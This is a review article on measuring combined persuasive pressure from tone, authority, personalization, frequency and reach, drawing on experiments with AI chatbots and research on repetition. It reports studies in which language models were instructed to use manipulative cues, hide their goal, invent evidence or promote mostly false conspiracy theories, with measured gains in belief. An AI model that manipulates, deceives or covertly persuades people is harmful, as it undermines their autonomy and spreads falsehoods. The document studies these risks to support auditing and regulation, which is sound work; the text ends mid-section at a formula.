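# Measuring total persuasive pressure across tone, authority, personalization, frequency and reach

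## What is persuasive pressure, and why measure it as a total?

Persuasive pressure is the push a system applies to people's beliefs or choices. The system may be a chatbot, an advertising campaign, a shopping website or a recommender system (software that selects and orders what each user sees). Total persuasive pressure is the combined push on a whole population, counting every feature of the influence and everyone it reaches. Researchers have studied most of these features for decades, but usually one at a time and with different measures.

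A lever is a feature of influence that someone can turn up or down. The five main levers are tone, authority, personalization, frequency and reach. Tone is the warmth, confidence, emotion or urgency of a message. A hotel website increases the urgency when it displays "only one room left". Authority is whatever makes the source seem worth believing, such as the white coat on an actor in a toothpaste advertisement. Personalization means fitting the message to what the sender knows about the recipient, as when a supermarket sends nappy coupons to new parents. Frequency is the number of times one person sees or hears the message in a given period. A radio jingle that a commuter hears every morning has a high frequency. Reach is the number of different people who see or hear the message at least once. A poster in a central station reaches more people than the same poster in a village hall.

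Each time a person sees or hears the message counts as one exposure. A commuter who hears a jingle twenty times in a month adds twenty exposures but only one person to the jingle's reach. The effect per exposure is the average change in belief or behaviour that one exposure causes, compared with no exposure. Even a tiny effect per exposure can matter a great deal if there are enough exposures.

### Persuasion, manipulation, nudging and coercion

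*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats coercion, exploitation and persuasion as kinds of influence. Coercion works through "irresistible incentives", such as an imminent threat of bodily harm. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of a person's circumstances. Persuasion, such as a sales pitch, shapes a belief or an action in a way that the person could, at least in theory, resist.

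Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's ability to decide. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a form of manipulation, but a manipulator may also succeed without saying anything false, such as by playing on someone's guilt. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational and manipulative persuasion is hard to maintain in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body.

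*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps this scheme and distinguishes manipulation from coercion and nudging. It defines coercion as forcibly restricting a person's options, and nudging as changing how those options are arranged, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level and cake behind the counter. The boundary around nudging is unclear, however, since El-Sayed and colleagues list default options and decoys among the mechanisms of AI persuasion. A pre-ticked box influences people whatever it is called, so it belongs in a measure of total pressure. Coercion does not, because persuasion presupposes that a person can refuse.

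### Push, effect and wrong

How hard a system pushes people, how much they change and whether the system wrongs anyone are separate questions. The push is an input that an auditor can measure by counting things like urgent phrases, fake experts and repeated notifications. The change in people is an effect, and detecting it requires comparing people who were exposed to the influence with people who were not. Whether the system wrongs anyone is a moral judgement.

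Persuasive input can increase without a detectable change in its effect, as Akbulut and colleagues found in experiments with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro model argued for one side of a public policy, one of two investments or one of two food supplements. In one version, the researchers instructed it to use manipulative cues, which are recognisable moves such as an appeal to fear or false urgency. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but no such instruction. They counted cues only in the policy conversations, where 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one cue with the instruction and 8.8% without it. Yet the two versions of those conversations did not differ detectably in how many participants changed their views or acted on them. In the finance and health experiments, however, the instruction did raise at least one measure of belief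 change.

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy, even if no other harm follows. Outcome harm is the damage that results from being persuaded, and honest persuasion can cause it too. For example, an AI system might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

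Total pressure covers how hard a message pushes and what effect it has, but not whether it is morally acceptable. A truthful anti-smoking campaign with doctors on screen, a stirring tone and a slot every evening for a year could score very high without wronging anybody, while a swindler who lies to one widow scores close to zero and seriously wrongs her. A high total therefore gives a regulator a reason to look closer, but the regulator still has to judge separately whether the influence is acceptable.

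### Receiving and accepting a message

A message cannot persuade someone who never encounters it. The political scientist John Zaller based a model of public opinion on this idea in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In the model, a person must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. The course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* defines receiving a message as being exposed to it and comprehending it, so a viewer who is in the kitchen while an advertisement plays does not receive it. RAS stands for "receive, accept, sample", where "sample" refers to how people draw on whatever comes to mind when they answer a survey.

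The idea of two steps is older than the book. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, traced it to work from the 1960s. He maintained that the core model was still sound but admitted that the book had understated the opinions that political leaders cannot easily shape. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) tested Zaller's model on the 1988 Canadian election, which was fought over free trade with the United States. The results for reception were largely as expected, with 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knowing where the parties stood, compared with 30% of the least aware third. The model also predicts that aware voters rely more heavily on their existing values when they judge a message, but Dobrzynska and Blais found no sign of this. Their finding is a problem for Zaller's account of who accepts what, but it does not undermine the simpler claim that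 reception comes before acceptance, which is all that measuring total pressure requires.

Tone, authority and personalization mainly affect acceptance, though putting the reader's name in the subject line may also get an email opened. Reach affects reception. Frequency affects both, because repeating a message gives people who missed it another chance to see it and may also change how those who saw it the first time respond.

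Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that most research on AI persuasion has concentrated on acceptance, or whether a message persuades the people who receive it. Participants in a survey experiment have agreed to take part, so the message is sure to reach them. In one of the researchers' survey experiments, a chatbot raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points immediately after the conversation. Getting people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey was much harder. The researchers ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered a dollar for a conversation. It reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user made at least two statements, fewer than one for every hundred people who saw it.

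### The case for a total, and the lack of an agreed measure

A system can pass a test of one kind of persuasive pressure while exerting most of its pressure in another way. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that scores English text on 15 dimensions, including authority, emotion and urgency. The software searches for words and patterns associated with these dimensions, which makes it useful for comparing the rhetoric of two messages. But it scores only the text, so a flat, factual paragraph gets the same score whether one person reads it once or ten million people read it every day. A company that had to pass only this kind of test could do so by toning down its wording, even if it also doubled its notifications.

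Counting only the audience has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the strength of the message. Gross rating points, the advertising industry's standard measure, multiply reach by frequency, so a frightening falsehood and a dull public notice score the same if the same people saw them equally often. A mild message with a vast audience can persuade more people than a strong one with a small audience, and finding out when it does requires a calculation that includes both strength and audience.

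No field appears to have an agreed single measure that covers all five levers. Research on the marketing of food to children comes closest. The World Health Organization's *Draft guideline on policies to protect children* (2022) defines the impact of marketing as "a function of exposure and power". According to Knowledge4Policy's *Food and non-alcoholic beverage marketing to children and adolescents*, a European Commission page, exposure depends on reach and frequency, and power depends on the message's content and creative strategies. Exposure and power correspond roughly to receiving a message and accepting it. But personalization has no clear place in this definition, which also doesn't specify whether to add exposure and power, multiply them or combine them some other way.

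Researchers in Canada combined exposure and power into one score, though only for food marketing in sports and recreation centres. Their tool, FoodMATS, represents exposure by the count and repetition of food marketing (*Reliability and validity of a novel tool*). It represents power by the healthfulness of the product, the size of each display and the use of techniques that appeal to children or draw on sport. The audit *Food marketing in recreational sport settings in Canada* compared provinces with and without guidelines. The power of the marketing differed between the two groups, but the median combined scores, 42.7 and 43.3, did not differ significantly. The auditors thought their statistical test might partly explain this result. Still, the combined score alone would not have shown the difference in power.

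Researchers don't even agree on which components to measure. *Quantifying Child-Appeal* reports that no standardized framework exists for deciding whether a piece of marketing appeals to children. The review *Food and Beverage Marketing in Schools* called for a core set of universal measures and acknowledged that agreeing on them would be difficult.

### Units of measurement

Studies of the different levers report their results in different units, but they all compare people exposed to the influence with a control group, whose answers show what would have happened without it. The result depends on what the control group gets instead. Chen and colleagues showed theirs an unrelated video. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that argued for one side, so their figures measure how much more the chatbot influenced people than the cards did. This is a harder test than comparing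 the chatbot with nothing. The cards were unusually effective in the health experiment, which may partly explain why the chatbot looked weak there.

If support for a policy rises from 40% to 45%, it has risen by five percentage points. Many studies instead ask each person to mark a position on a scale from 0 to 100 and report the average movement in points on that scale. An average shift of five points may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, so it does not mean that 5% of people changed sides.

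The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. Dividing an effect by it lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured attitudes to a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, on a five-point scale. One openly persuasive conversation with a chatbot moved people by 0.49 points, or 0.36 standard deviations, since the standard deviation was roughly 1.4 points. On a single yes-or-no version of the question, the same conversation shifted support by 21 percentage points.

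An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, and a ratio of 1.0 means no effect. If 20 of 100 people in the control group change their minds and 80 do not, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 40 of 100 change their minds after talking to a chatbot, the odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Dividing 0.67 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of about 2.7, although the share of people who changed their minds only doubled.

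The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone whom the researchers assigned to receive an influence, including those it never reached. Velez and colleagues assigned some of their 3,160 participants to a chatbot that, for eight weeks, quietly argued against their view of basic income whenever a conversation gave it an opening. The intent-to-treat effect was 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval running from about zero to 0.069. Many of these participants never met the argument. Assignment raised the share who met it at least once by 51 percentage points, and dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people whom it did reach. (The division assumes that assignment had no effect on anyone who never met the argument.)

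That is still less than a fifth of the 0.36 from one open conversation, so poor reception accounts for only part of the gap. The hidden arguments were also less substantial. Sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

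## How much do tone, authority and personalization each add?

The stealth chatbot's arguments about basic income were thin and easy to miss, and a much larger experiment suggests that thin arguments are much less persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared rhetorical strategies, forms of personalization and ways of training a chatbot on the same scale. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and several universities, and the study was later published in *Science*.

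### The levers study

Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in three survey experiments. Each rated three statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model had instructions to argue for one of 707 positions. Conversations could last two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

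The researchers randomly assigned each conversation to one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Six others each described one strategy, and the eighth, called "mega", described all six and let the model choose.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) | Factual claims per conversation, third experiment |
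|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mega | Choose freely among the strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Use techniques from debates in the UK Parliament | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 | 6.9 |
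| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own moral values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | 2.4 |

People moved by 8.34 points on average with the basic prompt and by 10.60 with the information prompt. These averages differ by 2.26 points, but the researchers calculated the direct comparison separately and got 2.29. Storytelling and appeals to what others think had no detectable added effect. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than using no strategy, although even deep canvassing moved people by nearly 7 points compared with no conversation. The best and worst strategies differed by less than 4 points, so having the conversation mattered more than how the model conducted it.

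Hackenburg and colleagues limit these conclusions to the strategies as current AI carries them out. Deep canvassing, for example, was developed for human volunteers going door to door, and voters may respond differently to a person who listens patiently than to software instructed to listen.

### Facts, persuasion and accuracy

The information prompt probably worked because it led the model to make many factual claims. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Strategies that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion.

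The figure of 0.30 points per claim doesn't reliably predict how much additional claims will persuade. In the third experiment, the information prompt produced about 17 more claims than the basic prompt, which at that rate should have added more than 5 points, but the gain was 2.81. The norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt and persuaded people slightly less. Perhaps a statistic about how many people support a policy is weaker evidence than a statistic about what the policy does. The researchers randomized the strategies rather than the number of claims, so something else about the information prompt may explain part of its success.

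More claims also meant more false ones. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. The share was much lower when models had the information prompt. It was 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with 78% under the other prompts, and 45% for xAI's Grok-3, compared with 73%.

Falsehood itself did not seem to persuade people, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its persuasive effect did not increase. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the wider data, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive, once they accounted for the total number of claims.

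A calm, factual tone is therefore not evidence of low total pressure. An auditor who searched only for flattery, fear and urgency would find the study's most persuasive prompt harmless.

### Tone

None of the eight prompts in the levers study varied tone alone. A story changes a message's content as well as its emotional tone, so the study cannot show what warmth or confidence would add to an otherwise identical argument.

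*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) varied an AI assistant's warmth while keeping its arguments the same. In the study, 407 people in the UK learned about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended a budget for the project's risks that would leave less money for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. The assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. With about half the participants, it also used greetings, praised their questions and added emojis.

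Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, reducing its effect on confidence in the experts by about 7 points. The estimate is imprecise, and losses from under 1 point to nearly 14 would also fit the data. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent. Participants also rated the neutral assistant as fairly warm already, so the friendly version may have had little to gain. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a cheerful tone with emojis in a discussion of flood budgets than about warmth in general. Warmth might affect someone who is lonely or frightened quite differently.

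The researchers measured decisions and trust as well as confidence in the experts. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Warmth had no detectable effect on that share or on how much people trusted the assistant.

In an experiment on eating habits reported in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), some participants watched a second AI agent give in to the persuader. Their attitudes changed more if the session included a friendly icebreaker. But even the version with the icebreaker did not change attitudes significantly more than a version without a second agent, so it is unclear whether friendliness added anything to ordinary persuasion.

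There is less evidence on confidence. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty made people less inclined to trust the system and less likely to agree with its answers. This result is relevant to persuasion because agreement is closer to belief than to liking. It shows that hedging can make an answer less persuasive, but it doesn't show that a more confident tone would improve on a plain answer.

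The evidence on emotional appeals is mixed. Storytelling did no better than the basic prompt in the levers study. The manipulative cues tested by Akbulut and colleagues detectably changed beliefs in some experiments, but not in the policy experiment.

Researchers can easily mistake liking for persuasion. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who saw a persuasive chatbot as warm donated more to charity. That is only a correlation, and generous people may see more warmth in a chatbot. In the Harborview experiment, people who trusted the assistant's competence lost more confidence in the experts, but those who felt more emotional trust in it lost less. A scoring system that treated affection for a chatbot as evidence of its influence would have wrongly rated that second group as more influenced.

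### Authority: who seems to be speaking

A source may have authority because of who people think it is or because it presents an impressive set of facts. Labeling experiments test the effect of identity by changing the description of the source while keeping the message the same.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested the label "AI-generated" on 1,500 UK adults. Their chatbot used the information prompt from the levers study and argued about issues on which that study had found people relatively easy to persuade. Support for the chatbot's position rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label changing persuasion by more than 3.7 points in either direction.

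The label alone had no measurable effect, and it gave people almost no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points, half the increase seen without the instructions. People in that group also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and they argued back more.

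*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on whether people respond differently when they believe they are talking to an AI rather than a human. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

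Tomaino traces this to a belief that an AI cannot change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many thought its position was hard-coded or that it had no real opinions. Arguing with it seemed pointless, so they produced fewer of the objections that might have protected their own view. This gave the AI influence, a kind of authority that did not depend on people thinking it an expert.

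Other experiments have not found the same advantage. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations about conspiracy theories were about equally persuasive whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. The subject may explain the difference. People can defend a morning run from personal experience, but most have few ready replies to a stream of evidence about a supposed plot, whoever supplies it. This is only a guess, because no experiment here compares the two kinds of subject directly.

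Findings on written messages also conflict. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study by Gallegos and colleagues in which AI labels did not make policy messages less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, cites a study by Teigen and colleagues in which labels could reduce the effect of political arguments. Given this evidence, an auditor should not assume that an AI label either protects people or adds to the pressure on them.

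Advertising research often measures which advertisement people prefer. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) asked 800 people to choose between advertisements written by AI and by humans. When both advertisements appealed to authority, people preferred the AI's version 63% of the time. Because both versions used authority, this result doesn't show how much authority adds. People may also prefer an advertisement without believing it.

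In the Harborview experiment, the experts' real credentials did little to stop people from changing their minds. More than half of the people who had sided with the experts changed their decision after talking to the assistant, which claimed no expertise. However, the experts had no chance to reply, and the participants had nothing at stake. The experiment also had no control group that reconsidered the decision without the assistant, so some people might have switched anyway.

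### Authority: a show of facts

A chatbot can make a claim look factual whether or not it is true, and few people can check it during a conversation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. A separate fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

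The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. In the second experiment, the ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar changes, a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. These figures compare belief before and after the conversation, because no group skipped it. Earlier studies with the same method found essentially no change among people who talked to the AI about something else.

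In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief rose by 4.6 points when the chatbot promoted a theory, roughly two-thirds less than before. When it argued against a theory, belief fell by 11.0 points, which was not detectably weaker than the earlier effect. These comparisons are between experiments with separate samples, but a difference in samples would not easily explain why the results for promoting and opposing a theory diverged.

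The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where the chatbot was supposed to promote a theory, it did not, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the chatbot did promote the theory, it had 64% of the ordinary model's effect. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

This seems to contradict the levers study, in which false claims had no special persuasive power, but the studies covered different subjects. Disputes about taxes or housing have plenty of true facts on both sides, so a model that has to be honest can still build a full case. A model that has to argue honestly for a false conspiracy theory soon runs short of true facts to use. If this difference explains the results, an accuracy rule will reduce pressure toward false conclusions much more than pressure on ordinary political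 opinions.

An accuracy rule doesn't stop a chatbot from misleading people with true statements. The chatbot can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them, and a fact-checker who tested each sentence separately would find few errors. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the quarter of conversations in which the chatbot's claims were most accurate still raised belief in the theory, by 11.5 points in the second experiment and 5.1 points in the third.

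The fourth experiment tested newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. The same prompt can thus raise or lower belief depending on the model, so an estimate of pressure based on the instructions alone could have the wrong sign.

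How much people liked the chatbot again poorly predicted how much it changed their beliefs. In the first experiment, people found the chatbot less adversarial and its arguments stronger when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it, but the size of its effect on belief did not differ significantly between the two. Changes in belief were also an unreliable predictor of behaviour. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory reduced the proportion of people willing to share a post in its favour by about 24 percentage points. Promoting a theory produced no clear increase, even with the models that had raised belief by 16 points or more.

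### Personalization: choosing the audience

Personalization can mean choosing whom to address or changing what to say to them. For example, a company might show one dog-food advertisement only to dog owners, or it might write separate versions for the owners of puppies and of elderly dogs. People often call both "targeting", but their effects can be very different.

The choice of audience can make a large difference. In the levers study, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points among all participants and 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position. A campaign that spoke only to opponents could have gained almost 6 points more per conversation with the same messages. Part of this gap comes from the scale's upper limit, since someone who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points. Opponents may also be less willing to start a conversation outside a paid survey.

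Costello and colleagues found a similar spread in how far a chatbot could move different people. They estimated the difference between people's belief in a theory after the chatbot argued for it and after the chatbot argued against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points for the most movable. People who trusted AI more were easier to move in either direction, while political views and age had no reliable association with susceptibility.

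Selecting an audience raises the average effect per exposure but usually reduces reach. For example, a campaign that addresses only the most persuadable quarter of a population doesn't reach the other three-quarters. An estimate of total pressure has to include both the higher average effect and any loss of reach.

### Personalization: changing the message

Changing the message had a much smaller effect in the levers study. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods:

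- They gave the model the participant's initial rating and written explanation.
- They trained models on earlier conversations that included this information and nine further details, such as age, education, ideology and party.
- They used a second model, with access to the same details, to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies.

Together, these personalization methods added 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The effect without personalization was 8.5 points, so personalization increased it by about 5%. No separate test found a gain of one point or more. By comparison, the effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage were 3.5 points apart.

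Other studies have found a benefit from personalization. According to Meguellati and colleagues, Matz and colleagues (2024) found in four studies that ChatGPT's messages worked better when they matched the recipient's psychological profile. In live debates run by Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 was more persuasive than its human opponent in roughly two-thirds of cases when it had demographic information about that person. However, Noels and colleagues report that Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found GPT-4's political messages persuasive in general, but tailoring them to the recipient did not make them more persuasive on the whole.

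One explanation is that the researchers had different kinds of information about each person. Age and party are crude clues to what someone cares about, and a personality profile may reveal more. The marketing researchers Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz favour this view. *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), a Kellogg Insight article about their work, suggests that demographic data may be too broad to be very useful and that values and personality are more promising. It describes an advertiser who assumes that a science-fiction fan will enjoy a fantasy film, when that fan can't stand dragons.

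Differences in the comparison group explain more of the conflict between the studies than differences in the personal data. Salvi and colleagues found a large effect with demographic data, while the levers study found a small one even though its models could read each participant's own reasons for holding an opinion. But Salvi and colleagues compared a personalized AI with a human, so their two-thirds figure combines the benefit of the personal data with any other advantage that GPT-4 had. Noels and colleagues report that GPT-4 without the data was about as persuasive as a human, which suggests that the data did help. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data would isolate that benefit most cleanly, and both the levers study and Hackenburg and Margetts made this kind of comparison.

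Experiments by Lin and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues summarize, show why a comparison group matters when measuring the effect of personalization. In the first three, every participant talked to a chatbot that had information about their political preferences. When the researchers later analyzed the conversations, personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, some participants received replies without personalization, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

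A generic chatbot is also a strong comparison condition, because it can read what a person writes and answer their particular objection even if it has no advance information about them. Both groups in a conversational experiment may therefore receive much of the benefit of tailoring. A printed advertisement or a single email cannot adapt in this way, so advance knowledge of the recipient could add more there. This would help to reconcile the results of Matz and colleagues with the levers study, but it would not explain why Hackenburg and Margetts found so little benefit from tailoring political messages.

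The outcome measure also makes the results harder to interpret. Noels and colleagues describe research by Simchon and colleagues in which people judged political advertisements that matched their personality to be more persuasive than generic ones. But people more readily judge an advertisement to be persuasive than change their minds because of it.

Obvious personalization can even make an assistant less persuasive. In half of the Harborview conversations, the assistant announced that it would explain the issue in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and then did so. With a neutral tone, this reduced its effect by about 7 points. The analogies made the answers longer without adding any evidence about the flood budget, and the announcement may have made people suspicious. Adding the warm tone recovered much of the loss, but the assistant was still no more persuasive than the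 plain version.

The most reliable figure for tailoring a political conversation is the 0.43 points from the levers study, because it comes from a very large sample and a direct comparison. The figure does not apply to every kind of personalization. An advertisement matched to someone's personality could persuade more, and a chatbot that clumsily mentions someone's hobbies could persuade less.

### The effects side by side

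The effects in this table cannot simply be added, because they come from different comparisons and sometimes from different outcomes. Outcomes measured in points use scales from 0 to 100.

| Lever and what changed | Effect | Outcome measure | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone: greetings, praise and emojis (Yazan and colleagues) | −7.2 points | Loss of confidence in experts | Neutral assistant with the same arguments |
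| Tone: storytelling (Hackenburg and colleagues) | −0.02 points | Political opinion | Basic prompt |
| Authority: AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | No detectable effect | Political opinion | Same chatbot without a label |
| Authority: label plus the chatbot's instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | −6.8 points | Political opinion | Same chatbot with the label only |
| Authority: belief that the speaker is an AI (Tomaino) | More persuasion | Opinion on everyday matters | AI-written replies that people attributed to a human |
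| Authority: instruction to give facts and evidence (Hackenburg and colleagues) | +2.29 points | Political opinion | Basic prompt |
| Authority: instruction to be accurate when promoting a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | Rise of 4.6 points instead of 11.9 | Belief in the theory | Same model without the instruction, in a separate experiment |
| Personalization: unannounced use of personal data (Hackenburg and colleagues) | +0.43 points | Political opinion | Conversations without the data |
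| Personalization: open references to the person's background (Yazan and colleagues) | −7.1 points | Loss of confidence in experts | Neutral assistant without the references |
| Personalization: GPT-4 with demographic data (Salvi and colleagues) | More persuasive in about two-thirds of debates | Persuasion in a live debate | Human opponent |

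## Does repeating a message keep adding to its effect?

The figures in the table above describe what people thought straight after a single conversation. Advertisers and chatbots reach the same people many times, so an estimate of total pressure also has to include what each repeat exposure adds. Multiplying the effect of one exposure by the number of exposures would usually overestimate the total, because later exposures tend to add less and part of the effect fades between them.

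### Liking and mere exposure

People often come to like an unfamiliar picture or name better just because they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017) pooled 268 curves from 81 articles in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Liking rose with repetition, leveled off and then fell. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, report that the peak came at about 62 exposures.

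This pattern appeared with images but not with sounds, so the figure of 62 can't be used to estimate how often a radio station can play a jingle before listeners tire of it. Even with images, the effect sometimes fails to appear. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes four experiments in which Chow and colleagues showed neutral faces a varying number of times to younger and older adults and found no evidence of a mere exposure effect in either group.

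### Belief and illusory truth

Repetition can also make a statement seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

Most experiments on this effect have used three repetitions or fewer. Hassan and Barber went up to 27. They showed 57 American adults obscure trivia statements and asked how interesting each one was. A week later, the participants rated the same statements, mixed with new ones, for truth on a scale from 1 to 6.

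| Exposures a week earlier | Average truth rating | Change per extra exposure since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 | – |
| 1 | 4.26 | +0.62 |
| 9 | 4.78 | +0.07 |
| 18 | 4.72 | −0.01 |
| 27 | 4.87 | +0.02 |

The first exposure added about ten times as much as each of the next eight, and the differences beyond nine exposures were not statistically significant. A logarithmic curve described the ratings better than a straight line. On such a curve, going from 10 exposures to 20 adds about as much as going from 20 to 40, so belief keeps rising, but each further gain of the same size takes far more repetition.

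In the newest meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found that the average effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones, and smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for trivia and similar statements (0.41).

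The effect of repetition was 0.47 when people simply read or heard a statement the first time, but only 0.10, and not clearly different from zero, when they had to judge its truth straight away. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern for advertising claims in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. Repeated claims seemed truer, except when people focused on accuracy. Someone half-watching a video feed is probably closer to the people who simply read or heard the statement, so the same number of repetitions may have more effect there than where people are on their guard.

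Measuring total pressure requires comparing exposed people with unexposed ones, but nearly all of these experiments compare the same person's ratings of repeated and new statements. Only 5 of the 366 effect sizes that Ye and colleagues collected came from comparisons between separate groups, and those averaged 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61. The illusory truth effect is therefore well established as a difference between statements, but there is very little evidence on how much repetition makes an exposed population differ from an unexposed one.

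### When advertisements wear out

Advertising researchers say that an advertisement has "worn in" when repetition starts to improve people's response, and "worn out" when further repetition has no effect or worsens it. Schmidt and Eisend (2015), in *Advertising Repetition*, pooled experiments and found that attitudes were most favorable at about ten exposures. Recall rose in a straight line and did not level off before the eighth exposure. Outside the laboratory, where viewers miss some broadcasts, ten exposures would take more than ten showings.

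Boredom is one possible reason for wear-out, and suspicion is another. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared one, three, five or seven times. Repetition itself made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Trivia gives readers no such reason for suspicion, so the absence of any decline after 27 exposures to it is weak evidence that a campaign slogan could be repeated as often without becoming less believable.

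### The carry-over formula

Participants in the trivia experiment saw every repetition in a single session of about an hour. Campaigns spread their exposures over weeks or months, and people forget some of what they have seen in the meantime. Advertising analysts represent this with a carry-over formula, also known as adstock:

a(t) = x(t) + k·a(t−1)

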